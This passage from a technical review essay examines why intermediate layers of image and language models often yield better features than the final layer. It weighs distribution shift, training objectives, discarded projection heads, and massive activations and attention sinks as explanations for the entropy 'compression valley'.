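| CIFAR-10, altered contrast | 77.95% | 97.23% | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.80% | 89.58% | 29.8 |

Odonnat and colleagues had no direct measure of distribution shift, so they ranked the datasets by accuracy after finetuning and treated lower accuracy as a sign of a larger shift. This is a rough proxy, because accuracy also depends on how hard the images are. Speckle noise destroys detail, so it would lower the accuracy of almost any model, whatever its training data. The corrupted sets also had no separate training images, so Odonnat and colleagues split each one, which left about 8,000 images for training, compared with 50,000 for ordinary CIFAR-10. The two datasets at the top of the ranking differ by only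 0.13 points.

The comparison between CIFAR-10 and its corrupted versions is the most informative because the objects and the ten labels are the same. If late layers do worse on the corrupted images, the difference must come from the images.

The finetuning result is weaker evidence than it looks, because finetuning does more than make the images familiar. It also trains the model on the test's labels through a classifier attached to the last layer, which would probably make that layer the best one even if unfamiliar images were not the problem. Training further on the target images without their labels would separate the two explanations.

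Odonnat and colleagues also probed eight points inside each block. On seven of the 11 datasets, including all the corrupted ones, the hidden units of the feed-forward part, just after its nonlinear function, gave the best accuracy. With speckle noise, for example, these units reached 63.4%, and the block's output reached 59.8%. On CIFAR-10, flowers and pets, they were the worst of the eight points. There are 3,072 of these units, four times the width of the residual stream, and a linear classifier on top of them amounts to a small nonlinear network. Some of their advantage may therefore come from a stronger probe.

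Odonnat and colleagues conclude that distribution shift is the main reason late layers do worse. Their evidence comes from one supervised model, which is too little to support such a general conclusion, but it does show that an image model can have a mid-layer advantage without autoregressive training.

### Shifted images with familiar labels

The ImageNet-21k model was tested on new labels as well as new images. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution), Uselis and Oh (2025) changed the images but kept the same labels. They trained linear probes on the layers of released image classifiers. In the stricter of their two settings, they trained the probes only on the original training data and used the shifted images only to choose a layer and test it.

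Using an earlier layer instead of the last one produced large gains for ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, on datasets where some groups are rare in training. A classifier trained on such a dataset can learn to rely on a misleading cue, such as a bird's background. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds.

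Transformers gained much less. Uselis and Oh also ran a setting in which the probes could learn from plenty of shifted images:

| Gain of the best earlier layer over the last, in points | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

The gain can be negative because Uselis and Oh excluded the last layer from the candidates. This also makes the positive values for ViT more credible, though they are small.

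To explain the gains, Uselis and Oh measured how far each layer separates test images from training images of the same group. If $d_l(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between the vectors of two sets of images at layer $l$, their sensitivity score is

$$s_l = \left|1 - \frac{d_l(\text{training},\text{test})}{d_l(\text{training},\text{training})}\right|$$

The score is zero when test images are as far from the training images as the training images are from each other. For rare groups, the score was much higher at the last layer than at intermediate layers. Uselis and Oh suggest that the network may have memorised its few training examples from these groups. Late layers would then place those examples correctly but misplace new images from the same groups.

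In these tests, then, the last layer of a transformer performs only slightly worse on new images if their labels are familiar. If the late layers of the ImageNet-21k model do much worse on corrupted CIFAR-10, a likely reason is that the model had never learned the CIFAR-10 labels, whereas the ViT that Uselis and Oh tested had. The cause seems to include how much the test task differs from the training task, so "distribution shift" may be too narrow a name for it.

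### Perception Encoder and its best layers

The gaps are larger in some contrastive models. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model trained to match images, and later videos, with their captions. Its largest version has 1.9 billion parameters and 50 layers. The model's final output works well for tasks close to this training. It correctly labels 85.4% of ImageNet photographs by matching them to class names.

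Other tasks work better with earlier layers. Bolya and colleagues compared several released models on tracking objects through a video and on segmentation, in which the model has to label every part of a scene. Each cell gives the score of the best layer, the score of the last layer and the position of the best one:

| Model | Training | Tracking | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | Contrastive, with captions | 39.4 / 37.1 (17 of 24) | 39.4 / 38.3 (19 of 24) |
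| SigLIP-so | Contrastive, with captions | 48.7 / 36.3 (16 of 27) | 40.1 / 38.3 (22 of 27) |
| Perception Encoder | Contrastive, with captions | 56.8 / 42.8 (32 of 50) | 41.5 / 38.6 (44 of 50) |
| AIMv2-3B | Autoregressive, patches and captions | 54.7 / 29.3 (13 of 24) | 41.6 / 31.9 (20 of 24) |
| DINOv2-g | Joint-embedding, images only | 58.5 / 58.5 (40 of 40) | 48.7 / 48.4 (37 of 40) |

Perception Encoder was trained without autoregression, yet it scores 14 points lower on tracking at its output than at layer 32. Its error in estimating depth from a photograph rises from 0.249 at layer 39 to 0.309 at the last layer.

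The effect also depends on the task when image features are fed to a language model. Bolya and colleagues connected layers 41, 47 and 50 to a language model, one at a time, and trained each combination. On questions about text in documents and charts, the average scores were 65.5, 65.9 and 56.6, so most of the loss came in the last three layers. On captioning, the scores rose from 112.8 to 115.7 to 116.7. Captioning is the closest of these tasks to the image model's training, and they report more generally that the decline is weaker for tasks close to the training objective.

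They found that tracking peaks early because attention changes after layer 32. Up to that layer, each patch attends mainly to its neighbourhood. From layer 33 on, every patch also attends to a few background patches, which seem to collect information about the whole image. Tracking compares patches directly, so it gets worse when global information replaces local detail. Segmentation and depth estimation can use the global information and peak later.

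The gap between the best layer and the last layer grew as the contrastive training improved. Bolya and colleagues started from an ordinary CLIP recipe and changed one thing at a time, such as image resolution or data augmentation. Together, the changes raised the best layer's score on object detection by almost 10 points, while the last layer stopped improving after the first change. Larger batches and a different optimiser, which help the model fit the contrastive loss, did not improve detection. Making the model larger also improved the best layer but not the last one. The mid-layer advantage can therefore grow because the middle layers improve, without the last layer getting worse.

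These results concern features, and none of them establishes a compression valley. Batra and colleagues found that in CLIP-B/32, another contrastive model, effective rank across photographs of cars was highest in the middle layers. They measured rank across images rather than within each image, but their result shows that the useful middle layers of a contrastive model need not have a low rank.

### Moving the best features to the last layer

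Bolya and colleagues then trained Perception Encoder further to move its good features to the final layer, a process they call alignment tuning. For language tasks, they removed the last three layers, attached a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to layer 47 and trained both on about 70 million examples. Afterwards, the last remaining layer performed best in every category of task, including locating an object from a description, which had no examples in the tuning data.

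This tuning used next-token prediction, the objective that Skean and colleagues say causes the mid-layer advantage. But the attached language model made the predictions, and the image encoder only had to supply useful input. An autoregressive loss does not by itself weaken the last layer's features in a network whose output goes into another network.

For spatial tasks, they trained the last layer to reproduce the features of the model's own layer 41 and to match patch similarities derived from SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects. The last layer's score rose from 42.8 to 61.5 on tracking, equalling the best layer, and from 38.6 to 48.9 on segmentation, within half a point of the best layer. The network still had 50 layers, so its depth had not made the last layer weak.

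### Layers that researchers discard

"Last layer" refers to different places in different models. In a language model, only a normalisation and one linear map separate the last layer from the loss. During training, an MAE encoder feeds a decoder that reconstructs the hidden patches. Joint-embedding models usually have a projection head, a small network that turns the encoder's output into the vectors that the loss compares. Researchers discard the decoder or head after training, so the "last" layer they probe was an inner layer of the full network during training.

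In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) put a three-layer head on a ResNet-50, trained the whole network with various objectives, and probed the encoder's output and every layer of the head. With joint-embedding objectives, ImageNet accuracy was up to about 30 points higher at the encoder's output than at the end of the head. With supervised training, accuracy was highest at the end of the head. Probing only the encoder of a joint-embedding model therefore misses a large loss of accuracy in the last layers of the trained network.

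Bordes and colleagues also changed the training task without changing the loss. SimCLR, a contrastive method, normally treats two altered copies of one photograph as a matching pair, but they paired different photographs of the same ImageNet class. The end of the head then gave better ImageNet accuracy than the encoder, so discarding the head no longer helped on that test. When they instead paired each photograph with a close neighbour found using another model, the gap between encoder and head shrank on several tests. Because the method and architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that the gap depends on how well the training task matches the test.

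Their supervised experiments support the same explanation. When a network was trained on 250 ImageNet classes, the best layer for those classes was at the end of its head. For groups of 250 other ImageNet classes, the best layer was earlier, around the top of the encoder. All the photographs come from ImageNet, so the new classes probably mattered more than any change in image style.

In another test, a network learned to predict the rotation of three-dimensional objects. Its last layer was best for predicting rotation, but the position of the light was easiest to read three to five layers earlier.

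Corrupting the images had a smaller effect. For a supervised network on a corrupted version of ImageNet, the error was 59.0 at the end of the head, 58.0 at the head's first layer and 63.3 at the encoder's output. The best layer moved only two layers back from the end, and the error there was one point lower. As with the transformers that Uselis and Oh tested, new images did less harm when the labels were familiar.

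The best layer also depended on how well the network was trained. Bordes and colleagues found similar accuracy at all the layers they compared in a supervised network that had overfitted its training images, but clear differences between layers in a better-trained one. Differences between released models can therefore come from optimiser settings as well as the training objective.

### DINOv2, MAE and SimMIM

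These experiments support the distance-from-training explanation and make it more precise. The layers nearest the training loss are the ones that specialise, so a model should show a mid-layer advantage only if the probed layers include those specialised layers. Bordes and colleagues mostly used ResNets and did not test masked models with a decoder. DINOv2 and MAE are therefore useful further tests, because researchers remove the final parts of both models before probing them.

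DINOv2 fits this explanation fairly well. It is also trained to produce good vectors for individual patches, and its last layer is the best or nearly the best for tracking and segmentation. However, it does badly at questions about text in images. Bolya and colleagues found that its performance on them peaks in the middle of the network and then drops sharply, so discarding the head after training does not make the last layer the best one for every unfamiliar task.

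*Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) classified single patches into categories such as road, car and bus by comparing them with their nearest neighbours. DINOv2 improved up to its last layer, and its score for buses rose from 0.059 at layer 9 to 0.729 at layer 12. The older DINO and a supervised ViT levelled off at layer 8 and fell slightly in the last two layers. DINO and DINOv2 are both joint-embedding models with a projection head, so removing the head cannot be the only reason for DINOv2's late improvement.

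Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, show that DINOv2's layers make different mistakes, which doesn't mean that any earlier layer is better overall than the last. They trained a separate classifier on each of the model's 12 layers and tested them on 16 datasets. On 18% to 76% of the images that the last layer got wrong, depending on the dataset, at least one earlier layer was right. This count ignores the images that an earlier layer gets wrong and the last one gets right. With 11 extra attempts, some corrections are also bound to be luck. On a dataset with only two classes, even the first layer corrected 1,794 of the last layer's 4,202 errors, because a wrong answer leaves only one alternative.

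MAE's steady rise on ImageNet fits the explanation, since MAE has a separate decoder. SimMIM, another masked model, has only a light prediction layer in place of a decoder, so its last layers have to prepare the pixels themselves. In the patch comparison, SimMIM did better than MAE in the middle layers, but its last three layers were about as poor as MAE's.

The nearest-neighbour test compares raw vectors, and MAE did poorly on it at all depths, so the test may miss information that a trained classifier could use. BEiT fits the explanation poorly because it improved through its last layers without a separate decoder. It predicts entries from a visual vocabulary instead of pixels, and these targets may be closer to object classes, but none of these comparisons varied the target alone.

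The results for newer models are mixed too. *Growing to See* (2026), which studies vision transformers that gain layers during training, reports layer-by-layer scores for versions of MAE and DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. Several curves flatten or fall slightly before the last layer, though not for every training method or test. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) found that an intermediate layer of V-JEPA 2, a joint-embedding video model, could beat the output that users normally take from it. Qwen3-VL, which is built on an autoregressive language model, was best at recognising actions in videos at its final layer. Autoregressive training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a mid-layer advantage.

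### What autoregressive training could still add

All these results are compatible with a narrower version of the autoregressive explanation. Under this version, other objectives may produce a mid-layer advantage on unfamiliar tasks, but next-token or next-patch prediction makes it larger, or produces it even on familiar data.

AIM, an autoregressive image model, gives some support to the claim that strong mid-layer features come from autoregressive training. Odonnat and colleagues state that the final layers always do better than intermediate ones on familiar data, but they base this on models finetuned on each test's labels. AIM's training images included ImageNet, and its best layer on ImageNet still came before the last. MAE and DINOv2, which are not autoregressive, kept improving to the last layer on the same test. None of the three models had labels as part of its training task, so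 neither unfamiliar images nor the lack of labels alone can explain why AIM peaked earlier.

AIM's discarded head should also have kept the encoder's last layer from specialising in the training task. But that head processes each patch separately, whereas MAE's decoder lets patches exchange information. AIM's encoder must therefore gather all the information the prediction needs from other patches, and its last layers may specialise more as a result. This could be tested by giving AIM a head with attention while still training it to predict the next patch.

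Bolya and colleagues' comparison is further evidence for the narrower claim. AIMv2, the only autoregressive model in the table, has the largest gaps between its best and last layers on tracking (25.4 points) and segmentation (9.7 points), even though it has a separate decoder with attention. But on depth estimation, its last layer's error was only 0.015 higher than its best layer's, compared with 0.031 for CLIP and 0.060 for Perception Encoder. All the models in the table that learned from captions have a gap on tracking, while DINOv2, which learned without them, has none. AIMv2 learned to predict captions as well as patches, so its large gap on tracking may come from the captions.

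## Whether massive activations cause the compression

A single token vector that is far longer than the rest may cause the compression valley, which is a more specific explanation than any training objective. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that such a vector forces a text's matrix-based entropy down. When they stopped the long vector from forming in three trained language models, the valley disappeared.

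### How one long token lowers entropy

Take the token vectors of one text, $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{T-1}$, as the rows of a matrix. Its largest singular value $\sigma_1$ comes from the direction $v$ that captures the most squared length:

$$\sigma_1^2 = \max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i (x_i^\top v)^2$$

Any direction one tries gives a lower bound on this maximum, and the proof uses the direction of the first token. The first token contributes all of its squared length, $M = \|x_0\|^2$. Every other token contributes only the part of its squared length that lies along $x_0$. If $R$ is the total squared length of the other tokens, $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of $R$ that lies along $x_0$, then

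$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

The total squared length of all tokens is $M + R$. Dividing by it gives a lower bound $p$ on anisotropy, the share of the strongest direction:

$$p_1 \ge p = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}$$

At most $1-p$ is left for the other directions. Entropy is highest when this remainder spreads evenly over all of them, so for a matrix of rank $r$

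$$H \le -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The first token's vector has length 100 and is at right angles to the other 99, which each have length 1. Then $M$ = 10,000, $R$ = 99 and $\alpha$ = 0, so $p$ = 10,000/10,099, or 99.0%. The three terms of the bound are 0.010, 0.045 and 0.045, so the entropy is at most about 0.10 nats. If all 100 vectors had equal length and were at right angles to each other, the entropy would be 4.6 nats.

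The bound depends on the length of the text as well as the length of the first token. These values also assume that the first token is at right angles to the others:

| Tokens in the text | Length of the first token relative to the others | Share of the first token's direction | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.6 nats |
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 3.0 nats |
| 100 | 100 | 99% | 0.10 nats |
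| 1,000 | 100 | 91% | 0.93 nats |

The valley can therefore look shallower on longer texts even if the model treats every token in the same way.

In the 100-token example, the entropy also barely changes with the directions of the ordinary tokens. The entropy of the whole text is 0.10 nats if the other 99 tokens are all at right angles to each other, and 0.055 nats if they are identical. Without the first token, it would be 4.6 nats in the first case and zero in the second.

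### Token lengths and entropy across layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked whether real models behave as the theorem predicts. In the six decoders they tested, the norm of the start token's representation grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at about the layer where entropy fell and attention sinks appeared. Averaged across models, the layer-to-layer change in this norm had a correlation of −0.9 with the change in entropy and 0.58 with the change in the share of heads that use the token as a sink. Because most of the change happens in one or two layers of each model, these correlations mainly show that the jumps coincide.

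They also compared the bound with the measured entropy in Pythia-410M, averaged over 100 texts. The bound was loose in the early layers but almost exact in the middle ones. They take this as proof that massive activations drive the compression. However, entropy cannot be negative, so an upper bound of 0.10 nats is always within 0.10 nats of the true value. The theorem therefore guarantees a close match in the middle layers once the first token's vector is long enough, regardless of the other tokens.

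Alignment with the first token contributed little, since $\alpha R$ stayed small compared with $M$. But $\alpha R/M$ would be small even if every token pointed in the same direction, as long as the first token had a large enough norm. So we can't tell from this comparison whether the ordinary tokens also become more alike.

Gemma 7B reaches the same low entropy in a different way. Its token vectors are all long at the input, and the early layers shorten every vector except the start token's. This fits the theorem, in which only the ratio $c$ matters. The theorem covers only one long token, but some models have several, and entropy can then stay somewhat higher. For example, two equally long tokens at right angles would give about 0.69 nats, however short the rest were.

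### Why the drop appears in the residual stream

A feed-forward block early in the network usually creates the long vector. Sun and colleagues worked out how this happens in Llama 2 7B. Each feed-forward block there multiplies two linear transformations of its input together, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For a few output coordinates $k$, one direction $s$ dominates the result:

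$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2$$

Here $h$ is the normalised input and $\lambda_k$ is very large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction $s$, so a token that lines up with $s$ produces extreme values in all of them at once, while other tokens produce none. This explains why the extreme values appear in a few fixed coordinates and on very few tokens.

Other models show a similar pattern. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token in Qwen3-4B looks normal until one layer, where normalisation makes it stand out and the feed-forward block then amplifies it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a single jump in activation size at the second block of Llama-3.2-1B. The middle blocks then add almost nothing to the extreme values, and the residual stream alone preserves them until the late blocks.

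This sequence may help explain why Skean and colleagues found the marked drop in entropy only after the model added each block's output to the residual stream. They interpret the residual connections as a noise filter that removes irrelevant detail.

The long token is a simpler explanation. Normalisation gives every token the same length before it enters a block, so the long token cannot dominate inside the block. Sun and colleagues also found that the middle blocks added values to the extreme coordinates that were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those already in the stream. Adding the block's output back to the stream then restores the token's full length, and with it the low entropy. No information about the text needs to be lost at that step.

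The two interpretations predict different feed-forward outputs from the block that creates the long vector. If the long token explains the drop, that output should already be highly compressed, because it contains one enormous row. If the residual connection acts as a filter, the output should be about as compressed as any other block's. Averaging over blocks would hide this difference.

Entropy can recover near the end of the network in two ways. Late blocks can cancel the massive activations, as Sun and colleagues found, or the model can lengthen the ordinary tokens. Either change lowers $c$ and so permits higher entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that models tend to lengthen the ordinary tokens, often from 40–60% depth onwards, and keep the start token somewhat longer than the rest. In their measurements, the ratio of lengths fell from over 1,000 to under 10.

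### Removing the long vector

To test the causal claim, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues intervened in trained models. At the layers where the long vector forms, they kept the attention output for the start token but set its feed-forward output to zero:

$$x_0^{(l+1)} = x_0^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_0^{(l)})$$

All other tokens went through the layer as usual. In Llama 3 8B, doing this at the first layer was enough. The start token's vector stayed at most twice as long as the others, whereas in the intact model it grows at least a hundred times longer. Entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The sinks also disappeared. The share of heads that gave the start token at least 30% of their attention on average fell from 85–100% to zero.

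The estimate of how much compression remains after the intervention depends on the unit of entropy. If the entropy is 0.5 bits, the text uses only about 1.4 directions and is still heavily compressed. But the captions of the paper's main plots label the quantity normalised entropy, a fraction of the maximum. On that reading, 0.5 for a text of 100 tokens means 2.3 nats, or about ten directions. The worked example fits this second reading better, since 0.10 nats is 0.02 as a fraction of the maximum but 0.14 in bits.

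Some models build up the long vector in more than one step. The intervention covered layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2-7B, and layer 0 and layers 5 to 7 in Pythia-410M. Removing one step weakened the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it. In Pythia-410M, capping the extreme values at progressively lower limits also raised entropy, according to the paper's main text. The caption of the matching plot describes more compression at lower limits. This is probably a mistake, since it contradicts the text and the theorem.

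Attention sinks responded less predictably than entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge that in some models the sinks persisted after the compression disappeared. Massive activations and sinks are therefore separable, and a model can have sinks without compression.

The interventions are much stronger evidence than any comparison of released models, because they change only one contribution to one token and keep the objective, data and architecture the same. They show that the deep valley in these three models depends on the start token having a large norm, but not whether the ordinary tokens also compress.

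### What remains without the first token

The direct way to answer that question is to delete the first row of the token matrix and compute the entropy of the rest, which requires no training or intervention on the model. A careful version would also leave out any other token whose vector has an extreme length. Neither Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nor Skean and colleagues reported this calculation.

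The intervention is an imperfect way to measure how varied the ordinary tokens are, because it changes those tokens too. In the intact model, many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to the start token and so add little to the other positions. After the intervention, these heads have to spread their attention over real words. This could mix the ordinary tokens more and make them more alike, in which case the entropy after the intervention would understate their variety in the intact model. The entropy of 0.4–0.5 in Llama 3 is therefore only a rough guide to that variety.

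Earlier measurements give conflicting hints. The smoother token paths in Pythia's middle layers show that training changes the ordinary tokens there. But Cheng and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors peaks at mid-depth, which suggests that these vectors vary in more ways there. Neither measurement gives the entropy of the ordinary tokens within a text.

It is also unknown whether the mid-layer advantage survives removing the long vector, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not train probes on the models they removed it from. If low entropy itself makes the features better, probe accuracy in the middle layers should fall once the entropy valley is gone. If the last layers do worse because they specialise in prediction, accuracy should still peak in the middle layers.

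A trained model may depend on its sink, which would complicate such a test. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to the strongest sink in Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 85% to 2%. If a similar intervention lowered probe accuracy, the cause could be damage to the model rather than the loss of compression.

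A fairer test would use models that never relied on a token with massive activations. Sun and colleagues report that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations while preserving attention sinks, and that either can be suppressed without harming language modelling. Probing every layer of such a model and of an ordinary one trained on the same data with the same objective would show whether the compression contributes to the strong mid-layer features.

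There is already a reason to doubt that it does. A start token with the same vector in every text gives a linear probe no useful information, and a last-token readout leaves it out.

The long token should hurt performance on tasks that compare raw vectors. In the 100-token example, it contributes a vector of length 1 to the average, while the 99 ordinary tokens, if at right angles to each other, together contribute a vector of length only about 0.1. Two unrelated texts would then have average vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

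### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless give the long token a central place in a general account of how decoders work, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine. It divides the network into three phases:

| Phase | Depth | Attention | Token lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | Spread over many tokens | Similar |
| Compress | 20–85% | Concentrated on the start token | Start token far longer |
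| Refine | 85–100% | Focused on particular positions | Similar again |

In the first phase, each position collects information broadly from its context, and the average entropy of the attention weights is above 0.7. The entropy falls to 0.3–0.4 once the long token appears, because many heads then attend mainly to the start token. The start token's value vector, the content a head copies from it, is close to zero, so these heads add almost nothing. The proposed purpose is to stop the mixing of information between tokens before they all become alike.

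In the last phase, many heads attend to the current token or the one just before it. Bloom-1.7B instead returns to broad mixing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute this to the model's different way of encoding token positions.

How strongly the middle layers use the sink depends on the text. In a set of 20,000 web texts, prompts with strong sinks differed clearly from prompts with weak sinks in the middle and late layers, but almost not at all in the early mixing. The long vector appears at the same layer whatever the text, so a model can have the same valley on two texts while its heads work quite differently.

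The account is also meant to explain why the best depth differs between tasks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested prediction at intermediate layers by applying the model's final output map to each layer's vectors. Perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error, fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy stayed roughly flat until 40–60% depth and then rose.

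Linear probes on the same questions gave a different curve, with accuracy highest at 25–75% depth and declining afterwards. The models were also the same, so only the use of the vectors differed. The MTEB scores also peaked at 25–75% depth.

The model learned its final output map for the last layer's vectors, so using that map to test early layers puts them at a disadvantage. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore repeated the multiple-choice tests on three models with a separately trained map for each layer. The pattern hardly changed, so the mismatched map alone does not explain why predictions improve late in the network.

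They attribute the peak in probe accuracy to the compression. In their view, a linear classifier can use features more easily when they are concentrated in a few dimensions, and the late layers then expand the features again for prediction. The theorem doesn't support this explanation, because the dominant dimension in the valley belongs to the start token and the theorem doesn't limit how many dimensions the ordinary tokens use.

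Another problem is that the start token in Llama 3 8B already has a very large norm after the first layer, which keeps entropy low through nearly the whole network. If low entropy were enough for good features, the early layers should do about as well as the middle ones, but probe accuracy still peaks in the middle. Something other than low entropy must improve the features between the first layer and the peak.

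*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports a dip in task scores at 40–60% depth, where entropy is low and starting to rise again, which also counts against this explanation. A linear probe was also least able to recover the original token's identity around that depth. A model with full attention showed a similar drop in performance, although its entropy stayed roughly constant across depth. That model started from Gemma 3 and was then trained to produce text embeddings, so several things changed at once. But the result shows that performance can fall and recover at mid-depth without a matching change in entropy.

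The three phases are therefore a useful description of attention and the lengths of token vectors in decoders. Their boundaries match changes in feature quality only loosely, and the interventions tested only the links among the long token vector, the attention sinks and the entropy.

### Long tokens without autoregressive training

The theorem applies to any matrix with one row of very large norm, however the model was trained. The role of autoregressive training therefore depends on whether other objectives also produce such rows.

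A causal mask makes the first position a convenient place for a massive activation. The first token can attend only to itself and is visible to every later position, so it can serve as a fixed reference for all of them. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as "implicit parameters" because the vector containing them is nearly the same whatever the text. With attention in both directions, every token's vector depends on the whole text, and no position automatically has this role.

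Pre-norm also limits the effect of a vector's length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* points out that length matters little in the forward pass, because each block normalises its input, but does affect the gradients during training. Both points concern the architecture, and a model with either property could be trained with a non-autoregressive objective.

Masked diffusion language models are a useful test because they generate text like a decoder but attend in both directions. Rulli and colleagues examined three of them. LLaDA-8B learned from scratch by restoring masked tokens, MMaDA-8B started from LLaDA, and Dream-7B started from an autoregressive model. All three had attention sinks. In LLaDA and Dream, the sinks often moved as the model filled in more of the text, and they frequently fell on white space, punctuation or tokens that were still masked.

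The diffusion models depended on their sinks much less than Llama did. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems when Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to the strongest sinks:

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| LLaDA-8B | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| MMaDA-8B | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

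They suggest this is because attention in both directions gives each token other routes to the information it needs, and because the model can postpone generating a token when the missing sink makes it uncertain. However, the procedures differed slightly. They chose the sinks for the diffusion models from the attention of all tokens at the previous step, and the sinks for Llama from the attention of the last token only.

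These experiments concern attention, and a token can be a sink without having a long vector. There is less evidence about vector length. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) studied LLaDA, Dream and the autoregressive Qwen2.5. They mention sink tokens with far higher magnitude than other tokens, but don't say in that passage which model has them. If LLaDA does, autoregressive training is not necessary for long vectors. If Dream does, they could be left over from its autoregressive initialization.

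Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured the length of value vectors instead. In LLaDA, the value vectors of sink tokens averaged 2.4 in length, compared with 7.6 for ordinary tokens. In Dream, the averages were 3.2 and 7.8. Attending to a sink therefore adds little, so sinks seem to do the same job in diffusion models as in decoders. But the model computes value vectors from the normalised input, so a short value vector does not show how long the token's vector is in the residual stream.

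Zhang and colleagues attribute the sinks to softmax, which makes each position's attention weights add up to one. The weights therefore have to go somewhere even when there is nothing useful to attend to. This is true under any training objective that uses softmax attention.

They also gave diffusion models a fixed sink, an extra token that attends only to itself but is visible to all others. In a model with half a billion parameters trained from scratch, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, rose from 31.6% to 40.4%. The causal mask gives a start token the same properties, but this model is not autoregressive. Measuring token lengths and entropy across its layers would show whether these properties are enough to create a valley.

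Earlier work cited by Rulli and colleagues reports that sinks also occur in vision transformers and text encoders. However, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which studies text-to-image models, defines a sink as the position that receives the most attention in a head at a given step. Every head has such a position, so finding one doesn't by itself show that the token there is unusual.

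*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds massive activations in all layers of image diffusion transformers of several sizes. The activations' magnitude depends mainly on the denoising stage and hardly at all on the text prompt. Massive activations therefore do not require autoregressive training.

However, they need not produce a valley. According to earlier work that *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* cites, these models have extreme values in the same coordinates of *every* image token. The tokens therefore share a large component, and none has a much larger norm than the rest. Entropy is low because $\alpha$ is close to one, not because $c$ is large. If the extreme values persist through all layers, entropy may be low throughout, without the fall and recovery that define a valley.

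### Autoregressive models without sinks or long tokens

Next-token training alone is not enough to produce attention sinks, since changing the attention mechanism can prevent them even when the objective stays the same. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, whose weights do not have to add up to one, and sinks did not appear in models with up to a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that gated attention, which lets a model turn down a head's output directly, can also suppress sinks.

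A model may still form a long token even when it doesn't need one as a sink. Each attention head in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight language models, has a learned number that can absorb attention, so the head can ignore every real token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations, low entropy and attention to the start token in the 20-billion-parameter version. They suggest that the model uses the long token to store a constant bias, since the learned number supplies no content.

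The sinks in GPT-OSS also appeared and disappeared from layer to layer. Its layers alternate between attention to the whole text and attention to a window of nearby tokens, and in the windowed layers most positions cannot attend to the start token. The start token's long vector remains in the residual stream through both kinds of layer. Here too, entropy follows the length of that vector more closely than the behaviour of the heads.

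Another design change failed to remove the long token. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave language models with 160 million and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the output, to test whether massive activations arise because the residual stream serves too many functions. The long start token reappeared in the new channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made the token more extreme. The paper takes this as evidence that massive activations serve a function.

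Sun and colleagues, by contrast, see the frequent pairing of massive activations and sinks as a by-product of architectural design. The two views are compatible if a long token is useful in models whose architecture permits one, but not necessary. The post-norm model in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* is consistent with this, since it had sinks but no persistent massive activations. Without a long token, the theorem no longer implies that an autoregressive model's entropy must be low, though the model's ordinary tokens could still become more alike.

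Researchers have so far tested the long-token explanation only on text. AIM, the image model with a valley, has no start token, and its patches attend to each other in both directions at test time. Skean and colleagues do not report the lengths of its patch vectors. If a few of these vectors are extremely long, the valley in AIM probably has the same cause as the one in Llama. If they all have similar lengths, the valley must come from either a large shared component or a real loss of variety, and subtracting the mean would distinguish between the two.

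## Experiments that change the training objective

The most direct test of the autoregressive explanation would be to train two copies of a network on the same data, one to predict the next token and the other on a different objective, and then measure entropy and probe accuracy at every layer. Existing studies each cover part of this. Some researchers trained matched models from scratch but evaluated each finished model only as a whole. Others examined the layers of models that differ in more than their objective. Still others switched a trained model to a new objective to see what changed.

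### Translation, next-token and masked training in one architecture

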